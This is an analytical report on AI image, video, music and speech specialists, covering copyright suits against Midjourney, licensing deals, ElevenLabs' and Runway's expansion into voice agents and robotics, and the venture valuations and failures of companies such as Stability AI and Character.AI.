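Disney and the film studio Universal (a separate company from Universal Music) sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued three months later. The court has combined the two cases. The studios object to Midjourney training on their images and to the pictures its users can make of characters such as Darth Vader, Bart Simpson and Superman.

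The second complaint makes this case different from Suno's. A new song in the style of an old one may be legal, but a new picture of a character like Yoda can infringe the copyright in that character. Midjourney could therefore win on training and still be liable for what its model produces. It might reduce that risk by blocking prompts and images that contain famous characters, which would cost far less than training a new model.

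Midjourney's main defence is fair use, but the company also argues that copying images from the internet is normal in the industry and that the studios do it themselves. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) quotes a filing of 29 June 2026 in which Midjourney argued that such conduct by the studios would be "powerful evidence" that their own industry regards this kind of copying as fair. The studios' lead lawyer had earlier called Midjourney's demands for information a "fishing expedition".

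Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or legally protected. Grant describes the ruling less precisely, as a denial of Midjourney's request for those details.

In July, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that it is liable for helping its users infringe copyright (contributory infringement). It relied on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited this kind of liability for internet providers. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Even if Midjourney succeeds, it will still face the claim that it infringed copyright itself.

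The studios will soon know what Midjourney trained on. On 29 September, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin approved a procedure that both sides had agreed. As PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) sets out, Midjourney must:

1. Find every place where it stores the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model.
2. Copy all of this data, including captions, to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts.
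3. Provide a list of the contents, and a sworn statement from a named person that nothing is missing.

The studios' lawyers can question that person under oath, and the two sides share the cost of the transfer. The order doesn't mean that Midjourney did anything wrong. But in Suno's case, access to the training data led to a claim over 60,202 recordings instead of 560, and the studios may likewise find many more of their works than they could identify without such access.

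A specialist's choice of data and captions can be one of its main advantages, and the procedure requires Midjourney to let its opponents' experts examine five generations of that work. Only outside lawyers and experts have access, which should keep the work away from the studios' own AI teams.

### What a licence buys

To get licences from Universal, Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin and the publisher Kobalt, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they make. This arrangement, which the industry calls a "walled garden", protects the labels by keeping the songs off Spotify, where they would compete with the labels' own. But it makes Udio far less useful to anyone who needs music for a video.

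Suno kept downloads but limited them. Since September, it has let subscribers download up to 20 songs a month on the $8 plan and 60 on the $24 plan, or 40 cents a song if they use the full allowance. Free users get seven downloads in total. Suno also pays its partners a share of its revenue and has promised to mark its audio so that others can identify it.

These deals protect a company only from the owners who sign them. The other two major labels had settled with Udio, but Sony sued it a second time in July 2026 over 30,117 recordings, as Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reports. At $150,000 per recording, damages could reach $4.5 billion.

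A licence with one owner can strengthen another's case. If Warner sells training rights, Universal and Sony can point to a working market for them and argue that Suno's unlicensed copying took sales from that market. They make this argument in their September complaint, and The Next Web's *Sony sued Udio again over 30,000 songs* describes Sony using it against Udio. The argument is circular, because a record company is owed a fee only if the copying needed permission. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected similar arguments from authors, while the judge in the Ross case accepted that a potential market for AI training data counted.

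Licensed data has a clearer benefit for companies that sell to cautious businesses. Adobe trained its Firefly image model mainly on its own stock library and on openly licensed or out-of-copyright images, and it promises to cover some customers' legal costs if they are sued over the results. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from AI generators, including Midjourney. If the labels' argument about v6 succeeds, a company that bought all its data properly could still face legal claims if some of that data came from another company's model that was trained on unlicensed work.

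A single studio's catalogue may be too small to train a model on. In 2024, Runway agreed to build a model for the film company Lionsgate using its film and television library. A year later TheWrap, citing a person familiar with the project, reported that the library was too small. A specialist might therefore need licences from several studios, and each could bargain harder knowing that the others' films are not enough.

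Training rights should be cheapest for speech. No small group of companies controls most recordings of people talking, and a developer can pay actors to record exactly what it needs. At a hypothetical $200 per finished hour, 10,000 hours would cost $2 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The developer also needs the speaker's consent to sell a copy of the voice. Two American actors who accused the speech company Lovo of cloning their voices lost most of their copyright claims in 2025, but a judge let them continue under New York laws that protect consumers and people's identities.

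Speech specialists therefore have an advantage in rights as well as in technology. In music, a licence mainly removes a legal threat, and in exchange the company gives up part of its revenue and some of its product's most useful features. The licence is still worth having if the alternative is a judgment the company can't pay. Suno had already attracted millions of users with unlicensed training when it got its first major licence, which probably gave it a stronger negotiating position than a newcomer would have.

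A licence also doesn't keep competitors out, because record companies can sell similar rights to others. Spotify, for example, is building its own tool for making covers and remixes, under agreements with Universal and Merlin, and will sell it as an add-on to Premium subscribers.

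## How specialists expand beyond their first modality

A speech or video model can lose first place within weeks, and competitors may be able to buy the same rights that a specialist buys. Specialists have therefore looked for income that doesn't depend on having the best model. ElevenLabs now sells complete customer-service agents. Runway is turning its video models into simulators and robot controllers. Runway also resells other developers' models, a business in which Higgsfield and fal have grown quickly.

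### ElevenLabs and customer service

An insurer that wants to renew policies by telephone needs more than a good voice. ElevenLabs says its platform for this, ElevenAgents, combines speech recognition, a language model of the customer's choice, text-to-speech and turn-taking. Customers also get a visual editor for planning the steps of a call, automated tests, analysis of past conversations and control over how long to keep recordings. ElevenLabs' engineers and researchers help customers adapt the agents to their industry and language.

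ElevenLabs (2026) reported in September that the agents handled more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February. The platform's annual recurring revenue (current subscription and contract income as a yearly rate) more than tripled over the same period. ElevenLabs therefore earned about as much per conversation as before, which suggests that discounts probably didn't drive the growth. The company links the agents to its growing enterprise business, which brings in 55% of revenue, but enterprises also buy dubbing and narration, so the agents' share is unclear.

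ElevenLabs depends heavily on general labs for the language model. Its *Models* page lists 22 models from OpenAI, 11 from Google and 10 from Anthropic, plus five open-weight models that it hosts itself. ElevenLabs charges the outside labs' published prices with no markup, so its profit has to come from the voice and the platform.

Its suppliers' decisions can disrupt its customers. In November 2026, for example, agents still running on two old Gemini models were due to move to newer ones, which may answer differently from the models the customer tested. A supplier can also cut off a company it sees as a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up.

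ElevenLabs limits this risk by switching automatically to a backup model when the first one fails. It can choose from three large labs and several open-weight developers, so it doesn't need any one of them. Its customers' call steps, tests and links to company records stay in place when the language model changes. Moving them to another platform would take much more work than changing the model, which is probably why the agent business is more secure than a lead in voice quality.

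Hosting language models next to the speech models also saves time. ElevenLabs reports that one of them, Qwen3-30b-a3b, produces its first sentence in under 150 milliseconds. If generating speech takes another 150 milliseconds, as it does with Eleven v4 Turbo, an agent with half a second to answer has 200 milliseconds left for everything else. But ElevenLabs recommends Qwen3-30b-a3b for lighter reasoning, so an agent handling a disputed insurance claim would probably still need a larger model.

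ElevenLabs now also offers its own Realtime models for voice agents. Customers who pick one don't choose the language model, because ElevenLabs manages it along with the voice and recognition settings. This could eventually let ElevenLabs change suppliers without its customers noticing. Other speech specialists also depend on other companies' language models for now. Deepgram (2026), for instance, offers voice agents that run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

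### Runway and world models

Runway's expansion takes it further from its original customers. In JDN's *Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique* (2026), its co-chief executive, Anastasis Germanidis, explained how the company turned a video generator into a world model. An ordinary generator produces a whole clip from a prompt, and the user can't intervene until it is finished. Runway altered its Gen-4.5 model to produce one frame at a time, so that each frame could respond to what the user had just done:

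next frame = model(earlier frames, user's latest action)

Runway announced GWM-1 in December 2025 with separate versions for explorable scenes, talking characters and robots. It planned to combine them in one model later.

A live video model has to meet a deadline for every frame. Runway's *Research Papers* describes talking characters that run at 24 frames a second, which allows about 42 milliseconds per frame, and the model takes 37. The character starts to answer 1.75 seconds after the user stops talking, more than three times the half-second limit for a voice agent. GWM Worlds 2, a research preview from September 2026, generates scenes with sound at the same frame rate while the user moves the camera and types instructions.

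Solaris, another adaptation of Gen-4.5, generates a working website or app as live video, without interface code. A shopper could drag a shirt onto a photo of themselves, and the model would draw the result. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) acknowledges that keeping text and layout stable has been difficult in generated video, and that drawing every frame costs more than serving a finished page. Solaris therefore seems better suited to a virtual showroom than to a bank statement, where a badly drawn digit could matter.

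### Why video might teach a robot to move

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The usual kind, a vision-language-action model, starts from a model trained on still images and text. It then has to learn how objects move from robot recordings, which are scarce and expensive.

Runway's alternative, Praxis-1, is a world action model, which predicts future video and robot movements together. The rules of probability split that task into two parts:

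P(video, actions | now) = P(video | now) × P(actions | video, now)

Here "now" means the current camera images and the instruction. The first part is the chance of a particular future, such as a cup sliding when pushed, and a model can learn this from ordinary video. The second part covers which joint movements would produce that future. Ordinary video contains no joint commands, so a model still needs robot recordings to learn the second part, but perhaps far fewer.

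*mimic-video* (2025) similarly argues that training on still images and text leaves a model "blind to physical causality". NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* adds that physical knowledge should carry over to unfamiliar places and new robots.

There are reasons to doubt that video models will transfer easily to robotics. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) argues that developers should train on video and actions together from the start, because a standard video generator uses later frames to work out earlier ones and a robot can't see the future. The robot's shape may matter too. In *From Video to Action*, the robot maker 1X partly credits its humanoid's similarity to a human body for how well internet video transfers to it. An industrial arm looks much less like the people in those videos, so they may help it less.

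Runway tested the central idea by training models on either web video or footage of remote-controlled robots, then fine-tuning them. *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports final placement errors of 16.1 and 16.0 centimetres, a difference too small to be meaningful. This supports the claim that cheap web video can replace expensive robot footage in early training. But an error of 16 centimetres would put a cup beside its saucer, so neither kind of video was enough for precise work in this test.

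Praxis-1 has done fairly well on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks that Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, designed for policies trained on real robots. These are selected results from NVIDIA's leaderboard in December 2026:

| Place | System | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 57.1% |
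| 5 | Praxis-1 (Runway) | World action model | 46.2% |
| Joint 6 | FLUX 3 Action (Black Forest Labs) | World action model | 42.9% |
| 8 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (NVIDIA) | World action model | 36.8% |
| Joint 11 | π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | Vision-language-action model | 28.0% |

Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) compares Praxis-1 only with the last three systems in this table. Praxis-1 succeeded 40 more times than FLUX 3 Action in 1,200 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. On the hardest tasks, however, Praxis-1 succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 28% for FLUX 3 Action.

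Evidence from real robots is more limited. In *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, O'Shei (2026) relays Runway's account of a test with the robot maker Noble Machines, in which the robot cleared an untidy pile of planks six times out of ten after 30 minutes of examples. Two other companies have adapted Praxis-1 to a factory arm and a warehouse robot.

Runway can also earn money from robotics without supplying the policy, by letting customers test their own policies inside generated video. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) compared eight policies this way, with about ten people grading each of 1,450 simulated runs. The scores correlated at 0.95 with results from real robots, though with only eight policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.99. The test covered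 one type of arm working at a table. It showed which policies were better but did not predict how often each would succeed.

### General models reach robotics too

NVIDIA's leaderboard is bad news for Runway because the top model comes from a general lab and beat video-trained specialists at a task it wasn't built for. OpenAI's models also overtook specialists quickly on another benchmark. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded at 0.9% of simulated tasks and GPT-6 Astra at 22.5%, ahead of all 40 specialist policies on the public leaderboard. The best specialist succeeded at 19.3% overall but was still far better than Astra at precise tasks, with a success rate of 16.8% against Astra's 4%.

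General models are slow, however. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra took nearly an hour per attempt on a benchmark it had almost mastered. Praxis-1 can run on a computer inside the robot, so it doesn't have to wait for a distant data centre. In the same paper, Astra succeeded on real robots in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. But the general models' disadvantage is shrinking. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes Astra robot agents with a 14% higher success rate and 65% fewer tokens.

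Specialist and general models may work best together. In one experiment in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a specialist policy alone succeeded 7% of the time, and Astra with prepared examples succeeded 30% of the time. When the specialist proposed movements and Astra checked them, success rose to 54%, but the combination used about twice as many tokens as Astra did without the specialist. This resembles ElevenLabs' agents, in which a general lab's model handles the reasoning and the specialist's model handles the part that has to be fast. The specialist policy in the experiment was π0.5, so the result doesn't show that video training is the best way to build the fast component.

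### Selling access to other developers' models

An aggregator makes money whichever model is ahead. Fal runs image and video models for developers and doesn't build its own foundation models, according to gen-ai.news' *AI inference startup Fal doubles its valuation to $16B as demand surges* (2026). Higgsfield sells creators and marketers a subscription to many companies' models, with ready-made camera moves and effects. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* includes Higgsfield in a "quiet renaissance" of video AI.

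A customer who always wants the best model should use an aggregator if:

markup × yearly spending < number of switches a year × cost of each switch

Suppose an advertising agency spends $50,000 a year on generated video, and the aggregator adds 10%, or $5,000. Each time the agency changes suppliers itself, it spends $2,000 of staff time on a new contract, new software and new prompts. If the lead changes hands four times a year, the aggregator saves it $3,000. If the lead changes only once, the agency would be $3,000 better off buying directly. (These figures are invented.)

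Constant changes at the top of the rankings help aggregators and hurt the developers whose models they sell. Aggregators also protect customers when a product disappears. When OpenAI shut down Sora's API, customers who used it through an aggregator could try a replacement without finding a new supplier.

By the same calculation, if the agency spent $200,000 a year, it would pay a $20,000 markup to avoid $8,000 in switching costs. Large customers therefore have good reason to buy directly unless the aggregator offers a discount. Aggregators also struggle to charge much because developers can sell the same model through several of them. Fal responds by competing on the speed and cost of running the models.

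Runway makes its own video models and also offers a competitor's. In 2026 it advertised Seedance, the video model of the Chinese general lab ByteDance, in banners across its website, including above Chen and colleagues' robotics study. By summer it was offering unlimited use of Seedance 2.5 on some plans for a limited time. Subscribers who prefer Seedance can keep using it with Runway's editing tools instead of leaving. But Runway presumably pays ByteDance for that use, which helps a competitor fund its next model.

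### Supplying larger platforms

Black Forest Labs reaches users by supplying its models to other companies' platforms. It names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the platforms that build on its models, Move the Needle reports. These platforms have huge audiences, so Black Forest Labs doesn't need a large sales team. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay the company $140 million over several years.

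However, all four customers could replace Black Forest Labs. Adobe has its own Firefly models, Canva bought the image developer Leonardo.ai in 2024, Microsoft has trained an image model, and Meta also licenses Midjourney's technology. Most users wouldn't notice if one of these companies changed the model behind its "generate" button. xAI has already replaced Black Forest Labs, adding FLUX to its Grok chatbot in August 2024 and introducing its own image model, Aurora, four months later.

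The platform also sets the price and keeps the data on users' choices. Open weights make Black Forest Labs less dependent on a few large buyers, because anyone can build on FLUX.

Robotics gives Black Forest Labs another type of customer. The company told Move the Needle that Audi had tested and deployed FLUX-mimic, which derives robot movements from the company's visual model. But competition is at least as intense in robotics as in images. FLUX 3 Action fell from second on NVIDIA's leaderboard on 23 October to joint sixth by early December.

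### What expansion costs

Germanidis admitted to JDN that entering too many fields is "undeniably" a risk. He said Runway was entering them in order, robotics and video games first and the life sciences later, and that storytelling was still its core business. Runway has also hired for the new work. In September 2026 it took on the team of Kinetix, a Paris lab that specialised in human motion (Runway (2026)).

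Runway's original product may still have suffered. Gen-4.5 fell from first place to well behind FLUX 3 in less than a year, while Runway was releasing world models, talking characters, generated interfaces and a robot policy. The timing is consistent with a loss of focus, though rivals with larger budgets might have overtaken Runway anyway.

ElevenLabs has been luckier or more careful, since it claimed first place in speech again while its agent business was tripling. Its speech and agent businesses help each other because every telephone agent needs a voice, and the company can learn from bad calls what to fix in its speech models. Runway's robotics and film businesses use the same video model but have almost no customers in common, so success with a warehouse robot won't make a film editor more likely to subscribe.

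Praxis-1 also earns Runway no licence fees, because its licence lets anyone use it commercially for free. Runway therefore has to earn money from robotics through hosting, simulation and support. NVIDIA, its partner in the Cosmos Coalition (*Introducing the Cosmos Coalition*, 2026), also gives away a competing model, but can profit from the chips that run both.

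## What venture financing and high valuations require

Runway can afford to give away a robot model because investors have put about $860 million into the company since 2018, according to 钛媒体's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*. Those investors expect to get back much more than they paid, so the higher the valuation when they invested, the faster the company has to grow. At late-2026 valuations, a specialist could double its revenue every two years and still disappoint its newest investors.

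### Rounds, preferred shares and tender offers

In a priced round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. Its valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. ElevenLabs raised $500 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $11 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs*). If the $11 billion includes the new money, as is usual, the investors bought about 4.5% of the company, and the price they paid for that stake set the valuation of the whole company. The new shares diluted earlier shareholders, who now owned a slightly smaller part of a company with a much higher valuation.

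Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary ones if someone buys the company. Under the most common terms, the investor receives:

payout = the larger of (amount invested) and (ownership share × sale price)

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company, valuing the company at $1 billion. If the company later sells for $300 million, the investor takes back the full $100 million rather than 10% of the price, which would be $30 million. Founders and staff, who mostly hold ordinary shares, divide the remaining $200 million. If the company sells for $2 billion, the investor converts to ordinary shares and takes $200 million.

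This protection makes a preferred share worth more than an ordinary one, but the headline valuation is calculated as if all shares were worth the same. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev studied 135 American start-ups with valuations above $1 billion and estimated in 2020 that the headline figures averaged 48% above fair value. An investor can accept a higher price in return for strong protection, and the founders can use the resulting valuation to impress customers and recruits.

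A company can also sell shares at two prices in one round and announce the higher valuation. *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026) describes such a plan at Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies. In a hypothetical even split, with $1 billion invested at a $30 billion valuation and $1 billion at $20 billion, the average price per share would imply a valuation of $24 billion.

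In a tender offer, staff and early investors sell shares they already own, so the company receives none of the money. In ElevenLabs' September 2026 tender, holders sold $300 million of shares, about 1.4% of the company, at a $22 billion valuation. ElevenLabs calls it an employee tender, but Dina (2026), in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’*, says existing investors sold too.

Staff gain most from a tender, because shares in a private company are otherwise hard to sell. The company benefits indirectly. Staniszewski told the news site Sifted that the sale would help ElevenLabs hire and keep researchers while competing with larger AI companies, Dina reports. Google can pay audio researchers in shares they can sell the same day, so a specialist without tenders has a weaker offer. So far, keeping ElevenLabs shares has been more profitable than selling them early. Those who sold in the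 company's $100 million tender in September 2025, at a $6.6 billion valuation, got roughly a third of what the same shares fetched a year later.

The money from a tender offer goes to the shareholders who sell, so the company can't spend it on chips. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported in the same month as the $22 billion sale that ElevenLabs was also seeking more than $500 million in new funding.

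### What investors paid for each dollar of revenue

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual recurring revenue (ARR). The table uses the published revenue figure closest in date to each valuation.

| Company | Date of price | Valuation | ARR and its date | Multiple | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | February 2026 | $11 billion | $330 million, end of 2025 | 33 | Completed round |
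| ElevenLabs | September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 million, September 2026 | 37 | Completed tender |
| ElevenLabs | November 2026 | $33 billion | $700 million, November 2026 | 47 | Early talks only |
| Suno | June 2026 | $5.4 billion | $300 million, February 2026 | 18 | Completed round |
| Runway | February 2026 | $5.3 billion | $200 million, September 2026 | 27 | Completed round |
| Black Forest Labs | December 2025 | $3.25 billion | Not published | Unknown | Completed round |
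| Higgsfield | August 2026 | $5.4 billion | $700 million, August 2026 | 8 | Completed round |
| Higgsfield | December 2026 | About $15 billion | $700 million, August 2026 | 21 | Talks only |
| OpenAI (general lab) | October 2025 | $500 billion | $20 billion, end of 2025 | 25 | Completed tender |
| Anthropic (general lab) | February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion, February 2026 | 27 | Completed round |
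| Mistral (general lab) | September 2026 | €21 billion | $400 million, early 2026 | About 60 | Completed round |

The $33 billion valuation for ElevenLabs comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*). The company plans to start that round in early 2027, so the price could change or the deal could fall through. Higgsfield's $15 billion valuation has a similar source (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI video startup Higgsfield nears a $15bn valuation, Bloomberg reports*), though that deal seems closer to completion.

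Some valuations and revenue figures come from different dates, which distorts the multiples. Runway's revenue in February was presumably below $200 million, so its investors paid more than 27 times revenue. Suno's revenue had probably risen since February, so its June investors paid less than 18 times revenue. Mistral's true multiple was probably well under 60. Black Forest Labs' $140 million contract with Meta covers several years, so it can't be used in place of the missing ARR figure.

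Investors have paid more per dollar of revenue for ElevenLabs than for OpenAI or Anthropic. This is surprising because Anthropic said in February that its revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years, while ElevenLabs' revenue slightly more than doubled between the end of 2025 and November 2026. One possible reason is that a speech company needs far less computing power, so more of its revenue could eventually become profit. Investors may also find it easier to imagine a $22 billion company tripling in value than a $380 billion one, or they may have been too optimistic about ElevenLabs.

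Higgsfield's multiple was low in August because much of its revenue passes through to other companies. It sells its own models, such as Soul, but it also sells models from other labs and has to pay those labs. In a hypothetical example, an aggregator keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying suppliers and computing bills, and a specialist with its own model keeps 70 cents. An investor who pays $20 for each dollar kept would value the aggregator at 6 times revenue and the specialist at 14 times. The $15 billion valuation under discussion for Higgsfield would be 21 times revenue, which is a much more ambitious price for an aggregator than for a company that keeps more of its revenue. If Higgsfield reaches its target of $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, the same price would be 15 times revenue.

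### How fast revenue has to grow

A company's value is its revenue times its multiple. An investor who wants a particular return therefore needs:

required revenue growth = target return × today's multiple / later multiple

This is before dilution. The later multiple is usually lower because buyers pay less for slow-growing revenue. Mature software companies often sell for less than ten times revenue.

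Take the investors who bought into ElevenLabs at $22 billion, or 36.7 times revenue, and suppose that they want three times their money in five years. If the multiple falls to 10:

required growth = 3 × 36.7 / 10 = 11

ElevenLabs' revenue would have to rise 11-fold in five years, from $600 million to $6.6 billion. That is about 62% growth a year, because the fifth root of 11 is about 1.62. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses the price and revenue from the November talks.

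| Assumption | Revenue must reach | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold return in five years, multiple falls to 10 | $6.6 billion | 62% |
| Multiple stays at 37 | $1.8 billion | 25% |
| Multiple falls only to 20 | $3.3 billion | 41% |
| Multiple falls to 5 | $13.2 billion | 86% |
| Investors accept a twofold return | $4.4 billion | 49% |
| Investors only get their money back | $2.2 billion | 30% |
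| Investors wait seven years | $6.6 billion | 41% |
| Later rounds dilute them by 15% | $7.8 billion | 67% |
| They buy at $33 billion, with ARR of $700 million | $9.9 billion | 70% |

Investors' returns depend most on the company's later valuation multiple, which it has little control over. If ElevenLabs's multiple fell to 10, the company would have to grow by 30% a year for five years just for its investors to break even.

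It is unclear whether ElevenLabs is growing fast enough, because its recent growth rate depends on when its ARR reached $600 million. If that was in September, when the company reported the figure, ARR grew from $600 million to $700 million at a rate of about 150% a year. But Staniszewski did not dispute the $600 million figure in July, and if it was accurate then, the rate was about 59%, slightly less than the 62% in the first row. Such rates also get harder to sustain as a company grows. At 62% a year, ElevenLabs would have to add about $370 million of revenue in the first year and $2.5 billion in the fifth.

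Suno can grow more slowly, but its growth has to come from consumers. For investors to triple their money while its valuation falls from 18 to 10 times revenue, Suno's revenue would have to grow 40% a year to about $1.6 billion. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Suno has 2 million paying subscribers. Each brings in about $150 a year, so Suno would need nearly 11 million subscribers at that price to reach the revenue target.

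In *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, Goldman (2026) doubts that enough people want to make songs regularly to support such a valuation. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, who led her firm's investment in Suno, thinks they do. She told Lazarus that AI has made creation so easy that people will make songs for their own enjoyment, with no audience. She makes songs for her son. When Lazarus asked what would happen if Suno lost in court and had to pay the music industry a share, she declined to say.

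### What these prices encourage

High multiples make growth far more valuable than profit. If ElevenLabs kept 30% of its revenue as profit, which would be excellent for a company of its age, it would earn $180 million a year, less than 1% of its $22 billion valuation. Its newest investors can only make a good return if someone later buys their shares at a higher price. At a multiple of 37, each extra $10 million of ARR adds about $370 million to the company's value on paper. Delaying a product by three months therefore delays a gain worth much more than three months' sales, and this affects decisions about safety as well as features.

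Investors also prefer revenue that is likely to last, which favours business contracts. For example, suppose two companies with $100 million of ARR both want to grow by 62%, to $162 million. One sells monthly subscriptions and loses 5% of its customers each month, so only $54 million of the original revenue is left after a year and it has to sell $108 million of new subscriptions. The other sells annual contracts to businesses and loses 10% of its customers over the year, so it needs $72 million in new sales. These cancellation rates are invented, and the example ignores cancellations by new customers. ElevenLabs' move into customer service makes sense for this reason, whether or not it keeps its lead in speech quality.

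钛媒体 similarly argues that an advertising team's budget for one project runs out, while a technical department that has built Runway's models into its software will probably renew. But Runway hasn't said how its $200 million divides between these two kinds of customer, which 钛媒体 calls the most important unknown in Runway's valuation.

Outside money also changes how much a specialist spends on computing. Runway had raised more than ten times as much as HeyGen, which makes business videos with artificial presenters, when each had ARR of about $200 million. HeyGen had raised about $74 million and spent only around $25 million of it. Runway looks wasteful by comparison, though it could argue that HeyGen has no world model or robot policy, and that these could eventually earn more than video. Venture capital lets Runway develop them years before any customer will pay for them, and its valuation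 gives it a reason to, since few investors would pay 27 times revenue for a business that only sold editing tools.

Runway said it added more than $40 million of ARR in the first half of the second quarter. For investors to triple their money while its valuation multiple falls to 10, Runway's ARR needs to grow by just over 50% a year, or about $25 million a quarter at first. 钛媒体 would consider the case for Runway to have failed if it added less than $20 million of ARR in each of two consecutive quarters and also fell out of the top three for text-to-video quality.

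Venture investors eventually need to sell their shares, because their funds usually last about ten years. ElevenLabs has hired the finance chief who took the payments company Adyen public, and Staniszewski told Sifted he wants to be ready for a stock market listing in two to two and a half years. A company preparing for a listing needs several good quarters in a row, which is another reason to avoid anything that slows sales.

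Investors who bought at different times can disagree about when to sell. ElevenLabs' first round, in 2022, valued it at $9 million. If a company bought it for $5 billion, those first investors would make more than 500 times their money, before dilution. The February 2026 investors would get back only their $500 million, if they hold ordinary preferred shares (the terms are private). Anyone who bought unprotected shares in the September tender would lose about three-quarters of what they paid.

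A high valuation therefore makes a company harder to sell. A specialist with a modest valuation can accept an offer that would be disastrous for one that raised money at $22 billion. Hume was able to continue after Google hired its chief executive and several engineers, but ElevenLabs' late investors would strongly resist a similar deal because it could leave them with shares in a much weaker company.

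### Midjourney and Magnific

Midjourney has never taken venture capital. 晨阳 (2026), in *0融资、年赚34亿！AI生图王者首次出手，买下一家24人的AI占星公司*, puts Midjourney's yearly income at 3.4 billion yuan, or roughly $500 million. The Chinese wording could mean revenue or profit, but revenue is much more likely. The figure is an estimate because Midjourney doesn't publish accounts. If it is about right, Midjourney earned nearly as much as ElevenLabs did in September without selling any of the company to investors.

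No outside investor needs Midjourney to grow elevenfold. If it kept 30% of its revenue as profit (the invented margin used above), its owners could share $150 million a year without any growth. They can also spend money in ways the board of a venture-backed company might question. For example, in July 2026 Midjourney made its first acquisition, an AI astrology company with 24 employees.

Self-financing also limits Midjourney. It can only spend what its subscribers pay, so it can't lose hundreds of millions of dollars on a new generation of models in the hope of earning it back. It's hard to tell whether more money would have kept it at the top of the image rankings, since well-funded competitors lost their leads too. If the film studios win a large judgment, Midjourney will have to pay from its own savings or look for investors at a bad time.

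Midjourney had an unusually good start because it had paying customers when few companies could make attractive pictures. A new image company would find that harder now. But Magnific, which sells AI image and video tools, also grew without investors, passing $300 million of ARR before taking any outside funding (Constantin, 2026, *Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding*). It may raise money in 2027. A company that can wait this long has a much better negotiating position than one that needs cash to train its first model.

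### When growth doesn't arrive

Stability AI shows how quickly a specialist can get into trouble when its spending exceeds its revenue. The company became famous in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image model with open weights, and raised $101 million two months later at a valuation of about $1 billion. Forbes later reported that Stability expected to spend $99 million on computing and $54 million on staff and other costs in 2023, against revenue of $11 million. Millions of people used its model, but they could run it without paying Stability.

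Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. New investors rescued the company that June, after suppliers reportedly agreed to forgive about $100 million of debt. By then, several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left, and they later founded Black Forest Labs. The technology was good enough to support a successful company, but not one with Stability's costs.

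Character.AI did worse. It made companion chatbots rather than speech or image products, but its financing resembled that of many specialists. It was once worth more than $1 billion. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire its founders, in a deal that also bought out its venture investors at a profit. The company failed two years later.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Families had sued it over the suicides and self-harm of teenage users, and it settled several of the cases in January. The company had a large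 audience but did not earn enough to cover the cost of serving it. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, says the company was still losing a great deal of money after making its product worse for users.

An auction in early December produced two winning bids:

| Buyer | What it gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors | The app, brand, AI models and adult users' accounts | Over $32 million, of which $24.7 million in cash |
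| Disney | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and certain legal claims | $20 million |

The totals come from *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and the cash figure comes from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the bids barely exceed the debt that Character.AI reported when it filed for bankruptcy. Creditors are paid before all shareholders, including preferred shareholders, so anyone who still owned part of the company will probably receive little or nothing. The sale also needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

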